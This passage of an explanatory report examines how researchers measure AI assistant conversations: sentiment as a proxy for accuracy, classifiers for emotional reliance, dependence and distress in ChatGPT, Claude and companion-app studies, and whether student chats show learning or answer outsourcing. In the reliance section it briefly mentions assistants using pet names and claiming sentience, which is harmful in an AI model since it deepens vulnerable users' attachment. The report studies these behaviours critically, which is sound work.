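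One test compares users' closing tone after correct and incorrect answers, but it works only where someone can check the answers independently. The tenant who wrote "Perfect, thank you so much!" would count as a user pleased by an incorrect answer. If such users sound as happy as those who got correct answers, closing tone is not evidence of accuracy, though it may still be evidence of comfort. If users sound happier after correct answers, the analyst should check whether the questions were equally hard, because hard questions can produce both more errors and more frustration. Comparing different answers to the same question reduces that problem. The results may not carry over from code, where users often discover mistakes immediately, to legal advice, where they may never discover them.

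Outsiders often can't check whether personal advice is right. Researchers could instead compare conversations in which the assistant agreed with the user to ones in which it raised a reasonable objection. If users' sentiment improves more after agreement, but they later think better of the objections, then scoring conversations by that improvement favors relief over advice users came to value.

Analysts can survey users about their mood the same evening, then ask a month later whether the problem improved and whether they are glad they had the conversation. They should compare people who began in a similar mood, since those who started lowest had the most room to improve. If larger shifts toward a happier tone predict a better mood that evening but no progress after a month, the shift is a sign of short-term comfort. If they predict neither, the shift probably mostly reflects manners or how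 people tell their stories. Analysts should also compare the closing tone of users who answer the survey with that of users who ignore it, because those who answer may also be more inclined to say thank you.

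## Detecting emotional reliance, dependence and distress

Someone who talks to an assistant every night and feels better each time will score well on satisfaction and mood, even if they have stopped calling their friends. Researchers therefore use separate classifiers to look for signs that a person relies too heavily on an assistant or is in distress.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish emotional reliance from emotional overreliance. Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for comfort or to manage one's feelings, which can be harmless. It becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, replaces other people, or weakens someone's ability to decide for themselves. They don't define overreliance by the amount of use, because that would require deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much.

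### OpenAI's two-stage classifiers

Phang and colleagues named the 25 classifiers in their study of ChatGPT users EmoClassifiersV1. Five of them read a whole conversation and look for a broad theme: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem or potential dependence. The other twenty look for narrower signs:

- Twelve judge the user's messages, for example for requests for comfort or a stated preference for the chatbot over people.
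- Six judge the assistant's messages, for example for pet names or claims to be sentient.
- Two judge an exchange, meaning a user's message and the reply, for example for a relationship title such as "girlfriend".

Each narrow classifier belongs to one or more of the five broad classifiers and runs only if at least one of those returns yes. Otherwise the system records a no. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations contain little emotion, but the narrow classifiers can't find anything in conversations that their broad classifiers miss. If the broad classifiers pass 80% of the conversations in which users say they prefer the chatbot to people, and the narrow classifier recognises 90% of those, the system finds 72% of all such conversations.

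The model is instructed to ignore fiction the user is writing, but some of the questions are still too broad. The question about affectionate language also covers appreciation, such as "Thank you for being here", so it may pick up the same politeness that inflates sentiment scores. The question about distress when the chatbot is unavailable includes frustration at delays, which a programmer might express during an outage. The gate probably removes many such cases, because a conversation about broken code seldom suggests loneliness or dependence.

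### A small group of heavy users

Across more than 3 million conversations, heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did. They triggered some classifiers, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

Phang and colleagues then looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. Most of these users triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The classifiers fired regularly for the top tenth of users, and for a few people they fired in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for loneliness may not be the same people as the top tenth for pet names.

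As with changes in mood, an average would hide this small group, and a random sample of all users would contain very few of its members.

About 400 of these users had also answered OpenAI's survey. Those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and narrower ones for affection, seeking support and treating the chatbot as human. The classifiers therefore seem to detect something that users recognise in themselves. But some of this overlap is to be expected, because one classifier lists calling the chatbot a friend among its indicators. The respondents may also not be typical of these users, because they chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on the website, although the voice mode had started on phones. Considering ChatGPT a friend also doesn't necessarily make a person worse off.

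The researchers looked for change over time by fitting a line to the share of each user's daily conversations that triggered a classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group rose. The falling lines are only mildly reassuring because users entered the sample on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and some may have been going through an unusual period that was about to end anyway. The rising lines are also hard to interpret because the data don't show whether the rise came from the chatbot or from something else, such as a divorce or a lost job.

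Comparing voice with text shows that such data can easily mislead. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. When a randomised trial assigned people to voice or text, flagged conversations were not clearly more common among voice users, so people who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice.

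### Long conversations collect false alarms

In that trial, the narrow classifiers scored each message or exchange separately, and one positive result was enough to flag the whole conversation. This rule produces more false alarms in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of messages and its errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 2.5% for a conversation of 5 messages and 22% for one of 50. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more dependent even if they wrote the same way as everyone else.

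Phang and colleagues tested a correction. For a conversation with N judged messages, of which m triggered the classifier, they chose a standard length K and calculated:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. The score is therefore the chance that K messages picked at random include at least one flagged message. A conversation shorter than K keeps its original score of 0 or 1.

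With K set to 5, a conversation with one flag in 50 messages scores 0.1 instead of 1. If all the flags are false alarms at the 0.5% rate, the average score for long conversations falls from 22% to 2.5%, the same as for a five-message conversation. But the correction also lowers the score when a flag is true, so a 50-message conversation in which someone writes once that they can't get through the day without the assistant also scores 0.1. The adjusted score is therefore useful for comparing groups but not for finding people in danger.

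After the correction, people who used ChatGPT more still triggered the classifiers more often, though the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat relative to the rest. Length therefore explains only part of the pattern in the trial.

The formula doesn't apply directly to the 3 million conversations from ordinary users, because the model classified each of those as a whole, giving one answer per question. A longer transcript still contains more ambiguous remarks that might prompt a false yes, but the model may also miss one important line among hundreds, so length could bias the results in either direction. The published correction covers only the trial.

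### Counting reliance and harm separately

Even a perfect classifier for reliance would not show how many people were harmed by their reliance. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divided their Taxonomy of Relational Risks into a list of 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance and a list of 35 kinds of harm, from distress to divorce. A harm counts only if the conversation links it to the AI, so hurt at the chatbot's reply can count, but grief that a user brings to the chatbot does not.

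They applied the lists to chats that adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, two AI companion services. After removing transcripts that consisted only of role-play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five annotators read each transcript, and a label counted if most of them agreed.

At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of the flagged messages, a concentration similar to that in OpenAI's data. Observable harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

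The most common behaviours were treating the AI as a real companion and talking about one's private life, which is what people use companion apps for. Behaviours closer to the definition of overreliance were much rarer, so the figure of 63.2% does not mean that nearly two-thirds of these people were overreliant.

| Behaviour | Transcripts (of 114) | Annotator agreement (alpha) | Best detector (F1) |
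|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sharing one's private life | 35 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Trusting the AI's judgment on personal matters | 22 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Depending on the AI for comfort | 16 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Letting the AI interpret one's feelings or make major personal judgments | 13 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Calling the AI irreplaceable or better than people | 5 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
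| Feeling less need to talk to other people | 5 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively after trying to stop | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The researchers could calculate it for 36 labels. The other 13 were all harms that never appeared in the final data. The median alpha was 0.76, and besides compulsive return, the only label below 0.60 was distress after a conflict with the AI, at 0.58.

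The annotators may have disagreed about individual messages more than alpha suggests. For emotional contagion, in which the AI's tone visibly changes the user's mood, alpha was 0.76 and raw agreement was 72%. With yes-or-no labels and 72% agreement, alpha can't exceed about 0.44, so the two figures must have been calculated from different sets of decisions. The 72% may include only messages that at least one annotator had flagged.

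The researchers tested automatic detection with three models they could run on their own computers (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7), so that no intimate conversation went to an outside company. They considered a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 for the behaviour and its average F1 for messages with and without the behaviour was at least 0.80. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one satisfactory detector. Every detector missed every case of the other two, which are in the last rows of the table.

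This result is promising but optimistic, because the researchers tried 24 combinations of models and instructions for each behaviour and reported the best one, choosing and scoring it on the same data. One detector scored perfectly at finding users who said the AI made them feel less alone, but only seven messages in four transcripts showed that behaviour. The Kimi model found none of the test cases for it under any instructions.

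The test sets also contained one true case for every four others, a much higher share than in real conversations. One detector of trust in the AI's judgment had 94% precision in the test, but at the 1.6% rate in the full data, the same error rates would reduce its precision to about 48%. The actual drop may be smaller, because the researchers deliberately included difficult negative examples in the test.

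Nguyen and colleagues also found that harm often accompanied reliance, but some of the overlap comes from their labels, which count "emotional dependence" as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm. Dependency made up 11 of the 25 harms that accompanied emotional dependence. In other cases, the main problem was the chatbot's poor reply. When one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked for his name. He was distressed because it seemed not to have listened. The chatbot failed to support him, but his distress is weak evidence that he relied on it too much.

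### Potential and actual harm in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations, also separate risk from harm. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A conversation has the potential to disempower if it could move the user in one of these directions. They compare such a conversation to a visit to a doctor, who controls prescriptions and explains the illness. The doctor's position always creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether the patient is disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her own best interests.

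The framework treats reliance as one of four "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowerment themselves. The others are vulnerability, emotional attachment, and treating the assistant as an authority. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each factor on a four-level scale. The levels above "none" for reliance and vulnerability are roughly as follows.

| Level | Reliance and dependency | Vulnerability |
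|---|---|---|
| Mild | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the assistant | Some stress, with good support |
| Moderate | Distress when it is unavailable, and difficulty functioning without it | Acute distress or major disruption to the person's life |
| Severe | Inability to function without it | Acute crisis or an immediate risk to safety |

Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300 conversations. Severe potential for harm was less common, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations for each of the three kinds. To detect actual harm, the researchers looked for signs such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no cases of distorted value judgments, but people may seldom notice these or report them in the same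 conversation.

The rates depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. An assistant would therefore look safer overall if more programmers used it, even if the rate for relationship conversations stayed the same.

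As each amplifying factor became more severe, the potential for disempowerment generally rose, and so did the share of risky conversations that showed actual harm. This supports monitoring reliance as a warning sign. But the same model rated both the warning signs and the harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could have raised all the ratings.

The check against human raters was fairly lenient. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but a rater who always chose "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The classifier for treating the assistant as an authority also wrongly flagged conversations in which users had told Claude to call them "Master".

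### OpenAI's distress categories

OpenAI also looks for acute distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes it made to ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the changes cover psychotic or manic symptoms, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and emotional dependence on AI.

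The Decoder estimates that hundreds of thousands of users are at risk each week. If the figure were 700,000, it would be 0.1% of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in July 2025. That percentage isn't comparable with Sharma and colleagues' rates, which are shares of conversations rather than of weekly users.

Weekly counts of users have a problem similar to the one with long conversations. If one flagged conversation is enough to count a user, people who have more conversations are more likely to be counted by mistake. If everyone had ten conversations a week and a classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, it would flag about 0.1% of users, or 700,000 people, even if none of them were in distress.

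OpenAI's published improvements concern how ChatGPT replies. Responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards became 65–80% less common. The share of replies that followed the rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide. In an addendum to its GPT-5 safety report, OpenAI gives emotional reliance scores of 0.507 for the August 2025 version and 0.976 for the October version. It also warns that the error rates in these tests do not represent average traffic.

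A score of 0.976 means that ChatGPT nearly always replied as OpenAI wanted when a test prompt involved reliance. It doesn't measure whether fewer users became dependent, or whether the new replies helped those who did. For example, a reply that encourages someone to call a friend follows the rules even if they never call.

### When support becomes a problem

One person in Nguyen and colleagues' study often talked to a chatbot called Lexa about her stepfather and her relationship. She thanked it for making her feel better, and the researchers quote her message as an example of dependency and attachment. A sentiment classifier would probably score the same message as an improvement. Both could be right, since she may have felt relief and also come to need it. Lexa encouraged her to see a therapist, but she said she couldn't afford one, so without the chatbot she may have had no help.

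Psychologists' definitions of attachment and problematic use are stricter than those used in most classifiers. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with the psychological definitions. In classic attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, draws on their support to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite conflict and harm.

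The reviewers concluded that the 12 studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Neither frequent chatbot use nor using a chatbot for reassurance meets the definition of a disorder by itself. This is a good reason not to describe a classifier's "dependence" score as a rate of addiction.

The review gives much weaker grounds for thinking that nobody becomes attached or addicted. Studies that never measured loss of control can't show whether it occurred. The reviewers also did not pool the studies' results, and their set of studies was not exhaustive. They had to reconstruct how they selected the studies because they had lost the detailed records of their original search.

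There is also evidence of at least one part of attachment. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. These users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

Logs can show some of these criteria better than others. Turning to the assistant when distressed is often visible in a single message. Distress at separation may appear after an outage, or when a company retires a model and users write about missing it. Loss of control might appear in the timing of conversations, for example when someone says they are taking a week off and returns the next morning. Logs mostly don't show neglected work and friendships unless the user mentions them.

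### Why one conversation is rarely enough

Compulsive use is a pattern of returning again and again, so a single conversation can show it only if the user describes it. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues found only one message that showed it. Some of their transcripts covered months, but half of the 63 people with usable timestamps had histories of about two and a half hours or less.

Sharma and colleagues had to judge each conversation separately, so they identified severe reliance only where it was obvious within a single conversation. In one group of conversations, users asked for guidance on nearly everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Someone equally dependent who asks one calm question in each of 30 conversations a day would probably receive a rating of "none".

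Linking each user's conversations would make dependence much easier to detect. Suppose 1% of users are dependent and show a sign of it in half of their conversations, while everyone else triggers the classifier in 2% of theirs. If all users have the same number of conversations, only about 20% of the flagged conversations come from dependent users. Now suppose an analyst can see ten conversations per user and flags anyone with signs in at least five. If the conversations were independent, this would catch about 62% of the dependent users and fewer than one in a million of the others.

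Real conversations are not independent, so the improvement would be smaller. Someone whose mother has just died may seek comfort every evening for a month and trigger the classifier each time. How the conversations change over that time could help distinguish grief from growing dependence. If they get shorter and the person starts to mention a sister or a support group, the assistant may have helped them through a bad period. Conversations that get longer while the person stops mentioning other people are more concerning, although the person may still have friends and simply not mention them.

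OpenAI notes that signs of a risk of self-harm or harm to others can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary exchange. A classifier that reads one message at a time can miss a risk that is clear from the whole conversation.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company should need stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. If someone repeatedly asks the assistant to make decisions for them, the assistant could first ask what they think, which does little harm if the classifier is wrong. Restricting access or alerting another person could take away support from someone who has few alternatives, and the researchers argue that an automatic flag alone should never justify such a step.

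Better detection also reduces privacy, because it requires a lasting record of a person's distress and attachment. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could use the same record to keep that person talking.

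## Telling learning from answer outsourcing in student conversations

A student who hands in correct homework written by an assistant has completed the task and may be pleased with the help, but may have learned nothing. Researchers usually define learning as how well the student later performs without the assistant. Answer outsourcing means having the assistant do the work that the student needed to do to learn. One conversation can contain both, as when a student has the assistant format a report but asks careful questions about the statistics in it.

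### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tested this. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students who practised without AI.

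| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Both chatbots improved students' performance on the practice problems, but neither improved what students could do alone on the exam. The standard chatbot lowered exam performance, and the other's much larger practice gain did not carry over to the exam. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice.

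Asking the students would not have corrected the mistake. Those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among 52 programmers. Each person had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help. All 26 people with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of 26 without it ran out of time. But the group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). The paper calls this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.

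Both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks, and some people thanked the assistant when its code ran, so a satisfaction estimate would have missed the loss in learning. Self-reports were more accurate here than in the Turkish school, since the group without AI said they had learned more. But the quiz came right after the tasks, so it measured what people had understood, not what they would remember a month later.

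### Anthropic's four types of student conversation

In April 2025 Anthropic published a report on how university students use Claude. According to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, Anthropic started with a million conversations from accounts with university email addresses and kept 574,740 about academic work, all from an 18-day period.

The study sorted student conversations in two ways. The first was whether a conversation was direct, meaning the student wanted a result with little back-and-forth, or collaborative, meaning the student and Claude worked towards it together. The second was whether the conversation was about solving a problem or producing something, such as an essay. Each of the four combinations made up between 23% and 29% of conversations, and 47% of conversations were direct.

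The sample overrepresented computer science students, who made up 38.6% of users but only 5.4% of American students. It probably also included some university staff, and it excluded students who used personal email addresses.

Even with a perfect sample, the 47% would not measure how often students outsource answers, because someone who asks for the answer to a practice question may already have tried it and want to check. The Decoder notes that Anthropic could not tell cheating from studying without knowing what each conversation was for.

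The report also classified conversations by Bloom's taxonomy, a standard ranking of thinking skills. "Create" accounted for 39.8% and "Analyze" for 30.2%, compared with 10% for "Understand". These labels describe the work in a conversation but don't identify whether the student or Claude did it. When a student asks for an essay plan and pastes it into a document, Claude has done the creating, but a student who rejects the plan and argues for a better one has done much of the thinking.

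### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows why the distinction between direct and collaborative conversations can fail. They watched screen recordings of the people who had the assistant and sorted most of these people into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
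| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the code written, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who repeatedly asked for fixes had the most back-and-forth, with 5 to 15 messages each, and the lowest scores. A classifier that equates collaboration with learning would rank them near the top. The two people with the highest scores began exactly like those who outsourced everything and differed only in their later questions, so a classifier that used only the first message would have misclassified them.

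Looking for a question somewhere in the conversation isn't enough either. Of the 25 people with usable recordings, 21 asked for an explanation at least once, so most of them would have passed that test. Shen and Tamkin also found no notable difference in quiz scores between people who pasted the assistant's code and people who retyped it.

These contrasts are much weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers assigned the assistant at random, but people chose how to use it, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been better programmers or more interested in the library. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how AI changes the way people practise, points out that the groups are small and that nobody formally tested the differences between them.

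The high-scoring patterns may also have only avoided a loss of learning. Judging by the six averages, people with the assistant scored about 51% overall, which would put the group without it at around two-thirds. People who used the three high-scoring patterns averaged 69%, so they seem to have learned about as much as they would have without AI.

Some of the most useful evidence was outside the chat. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for people who had it, and the gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think fixing errors independently helped people learn. A conversation log doesn't show the errors people fix independently, and pasting an error into the chat can look like hard work.

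### Cues in the student's messages

A classifier that has only the chat log must rely on what students write. Five cues are easy to define, but each has an explanation that is innocent or reflects well on the student, and the log may not rule it out.

| Cue | Usual interpretation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The student shows an attempt | They have done some of the thinking | The attempt came from a classmate or another chatbot. Students who work on paper may show nothing. |
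| The student asks why | They want to understand | They are lost, or need one sentence of explanation to hand in. |
| The student asks for a hint | They want to do the rest themselves | Five hints in a row can add up to the full answer. |
| The student pastes the assignment | They want the assistant to do it | They are giving context for a narrow question, or checking finished work. |
| The student makes errors in later messages | The explanation did not work | They are practising. A student who copies correct answers makes no errors at all. |

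Context can make a cue more informative. A pasted assignment followed by "just give me the code" is better evidence of outsourcing than the pasted text alone. An error after an explanation is also more informative if the student made the same error before it. Analysts should therefore code each message in light of the earlier ones and record who contributed each step of the solution.

### Testing chat types against exam results

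McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2025), in *The StudyChat Dataset*, compared labels of this kind with exam results. They gave students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst a ChatGPT-like chatbot that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Students could use it however they liked for seven programming assignments, but not in the three exams. Over two semesters, 203 of 295 students agreed to take part, sending 16,851 messages in 2,214 conversations.

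GPT-4.1 gave each message one of 31 narrow labels, such as "write code" or "code explanation", grouped under eight broad ones. On 154 messages not used to develop the scheme, its chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.58 for the broad labels and 0.49 for the narrow ones. The humans agreed with one another about as much. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 0.74 for the broad labels. In the original paper, that figure is the agreement among four human annotators on the messages used to develop the scheme, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 labels new messages.

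The abstract reports that students who asked about concepts or wanted help with code tended to do better, and that those who had the chatbot write their reports did worse in exams. In the first semester, the report-writing group averaged 83.8% in exams, compared with about 89% for students who asked about code. All groups had similar marks on the assignments, where they could use the chatbot. Similar assignment marks but lower exam marks are what we would expect if the report-writing group had outsourced its work. But after the researchers accounted for students' earlier marks, knowing which group a student was in did not significantly improve predictions of any assignment or exam mark (the lowest p-value was 0.06).

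The results for individual labels are no more reliable. Adding counts of the 31 narrow labels raised the share of variation in marks that the model explained by 0.31 in one semester and 0.23 in the other. In a class of 100 students, adding 31 columns of random numbers would raise it by about 0.26. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that these models probably overfit.

They also list 20 statistically significant links between a label and a mark. If every label had appeared in every analysis, there would have been 702 links to test, and about 35 would have been significant by chance. In one of the 20, students who thanked the chatbot more often did worse in the spring final. This could easily be a fluke, though if real it would illustrate the problem with satisfaction scores. The positive link between conceptual questions and the first spring exam, which did not appear in the autumn, could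 easily be a fluke too.

The labels may still contain useful information. Disagreements over labels would hide part of any real relationship, and each exam covered a whole module, while a conversation usually covered one problem. But nobody could use these results to tell from a student's chats how much the student had learned.

*Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (Lepp, 2026), a survey of 210 students at the University of Tartu in Estonia, gives another reason for caution. The students could use AI for homework but not in tests. One group of 32 seemed to use it wisely, often asking for explanations and help with errors but seldom for code. Their results in the AI-free assessments did not differ significantly from those of any other group, including students who used AI heavily for everything and students who never used it.

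Students who asked for explanations more often tended to score slightly lower on the first test (a correlation of −0.17), as did those who asked for code more often (−0.16). The most likely reason is that struggling students ask for more help of every kind. Lepp relied on students' memories of their AI use, not on logs, and could have missed small differences between the groups. Still, if weaker students ask more questions, a classifier that counts questions may partly measure who finds the course hard.

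### OpenAI's measures of learning

OpenAI is building classifiers specifically for learning. Its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) first describes a randomised trial of study mode, a version of ChatGPT instructed to guide students through a problem and check their understanding. More than 300 college students prepared for two exams. One group used ordinary online resources, such as Google and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. The others had access to one of two versions of study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes.

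Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who were not. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The analysis counted everyone offered study mode, however much they used it, so keener students choosing to use it can't explain the result. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether the tutoring instructions made the difference. The results are also preliminary.

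The same announcement introduces the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. One set of classifiers finds "learning moments" in conversations and labels features such as engagement and error correction. Another scores each moment on whether the learner achieved their objective and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles. A third tracks changes over time in each learner's persistence and in how they plan their work. The suite also includes standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and schools can add exam results.

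Like measures of task success, the scores for individual moments could count outsourcing as a success if the student's objective was to finish the homework. The score for teaching principles depends partly on how the assistant behaved, so a new model version that checked understanding more often could score higher even if students replied "yes, got it" every time and learned no more than before.

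OpenAI has not yet published a comparison of these scores with exam results. It is studying the suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford, following nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) said in March that no long-term study had yet shown how generative AI affects learning. Durham University's commentary *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is more suspicious, noting that the company announced a new measure after mixed results on an ordinary one. The suspicion is reasonable, and the best way to address it would be to show that the new scores predict marks in exams that OpenAI did not design.

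### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose two students get the same exercise. A bag holds three red balls and five blue ones, and someone draws two without putting the first one back. What is the chance that both are red? The answer is 3/8 × 2/7, or 3/28.

Maya pastes the exercise with her own answer, 9/64, and asks for a hint. The assistant reminds her that the first ball stays out of the bag. She tries 3/8 × 2/8, and the assistant asks how many balls are left altogether. She asks why that matters, and after the assistant explains, she writes 3/28.

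Daniel pastes the exercise and asks for the answer. The assistant gives him 3/28 with the working. He asks why the second fraction is 2/7, and the assistant explains. He then asks for a version he can hand in and finishes with "great, thanks".

| Student's message | Codes for Maya | Codes for Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pasted assignment, attempt (wrong), request for a hint | Pasted assignment, request for the answer |
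| Second | Attempt (wrong) | Question about why |
| Third | Question about why | Request for text to hand in |
| Fourth | Attempt (right) | Thanks |

Both conversations ended with the task completed, and Daniel's would probably get the higher satisfaction estimate. A rule that checks for any "why" question would rate the two equally, while a count of attempts would favour Maya's.

The codes support the fairly narrow claim that Maya did more of the visible reasoning than Daniel. She offered three answers and corrected the last one herself after two prompts and an explanation. Daniel asked for a complete solution before showing any work, then asked one question about it.

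The codes do not show that Maya learned more than Daniel. Maya may have worked out what the assistant wanted from its hints without seeing the general rule, and her repeated attempts and corrections somewhat resemble the pattern of the programmers who scored 24%. Daniel may have solved the problem on paper first. Even if he hadn't, one good question might have been enough, since the two programmers who got the code first and asked about it afterwards scored 86%. Codes from thousands of such students would support a claim about average learning only once someone had shown that the same codes predict unaided performance on similar work.

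### Evidence from outside the chat

The most useful extra evidence would be the students' answers to two new problems, given some weeks later without AI. The first could ask for the chance of drawing two green balls, without replacement, from a bag of four green and six yellow (2/15), which would test whether they can repeat the method. The second could be about dealing cards, to test whether they recognise the same idea in a different setting. If Daniel solves both and Maya solves neither, the codes were misleading.

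A short test beforehand is just as important. If Daniel could already solve problems like this one, he lost nothing by outsourcing it, and a good mark later would not mean that the assistant had taught him anything. Researchers would also need to know what other help the students had, because Maya's first attempt could have come from another chatbot and Daniel might have gone to a revision class the next day.

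The later test needs supervision. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings. If students did the same on an online quiz, their scores would again partly reflect the assistant's ability.

Even good records of learning do not establish which behaviour caused it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, points out that Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot but not how students thought or worked while using it. To test whether attempting a problem first helps, researchers could have the assistant ask a randomly chosen half of the students for an attempt before it explains anything.

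Few researchers outside the universities and companies that hold the existing data can do this work. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations from five educational datasets, of which only StudyChat was public. Ethics and privacy rules prevented the release of the other four. Conversations linked to exam marks are the most useful for testing whether a classifier detects learning, but the marks make them even more sensitive, so they are among the hardest to share.

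## Validating a classifier and correcting for its errors

Exam marks are a demanding test for a classifier that detects learning, because they don't appear in the chat. Researchers have used easier tests for most of the classifiers described so far, comparing their output with users' own reports or with labels from people who had read the text.

### Four tests of increasing difficulty

1. *Agreement with readers.* People label the transcripts, and researchers compare their labels with the classifier's. This test shows whether the classifier applies its instructions as a person would.
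2. *Agreement with the user.* Researchers ask the people who had the conversations how satisfied, distressed or attached they were.
3. *Prediction of later outcomes.* The score has to predict something that happens after the conversation, such as an exam mark or a returned deposit.
4. *Response to a known change.* Researchers deliberately make the help better or worse and check that the score follows. They also change something irrelevant and check that the score stays put.

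The last test is the hardest because a score can predict outcomes for the wrong reason. If strong students write longer questions, a classifier that mostly measures length will predict exam marks, but its scores will not fall when the tutoring gets worse.

The table gives the hardest test that each classifier faced in the studies described earlier.

| Classifier | Hardest test faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
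| OpenAI's interaction-quality classifier (Chatterji and colleagues) | User's report | Compared with thumbs ratings, which few people give |
| SPUR-style satisfaction rubric | User's report | Barely better than flagging every reply |
| LLM-Rubric (Hashemi and colleagues) | User's report | Correlation of 0.35 with users' ratings |
| Sentiment classifier (Anthropic) | Readers | Tested on reviews and tweets, not chats |
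| PAIR's mood estimates (Quan and colleagues) | User's report | Good on mood, poor on change in mood |
| Sentiment shift in the mindfulness trial (Ye and colleagues) | User's report | Matched readers, but reported mood changed much less |
| EmoClassifiersV1 (Phang and colleagues) | User's report | Several fired more often for people who called ChatGPT a friend |
| Disempowerment ratings (Sharma and colleagues) | Readers | Over 95% within one level |
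| Overreliance detectors (Nguyen and colleagues) | Readers | Satisfactory for 12 of 14 behaviours |
| StudyChat message labels (McNichols and colleagues) | Later outcome | No reliable link with exam marks |

None of these studies included the fourth test. A classifier's place in the table is also a poor guide to its quality, since the StudyChat labels did badly on one of the hardest tests.

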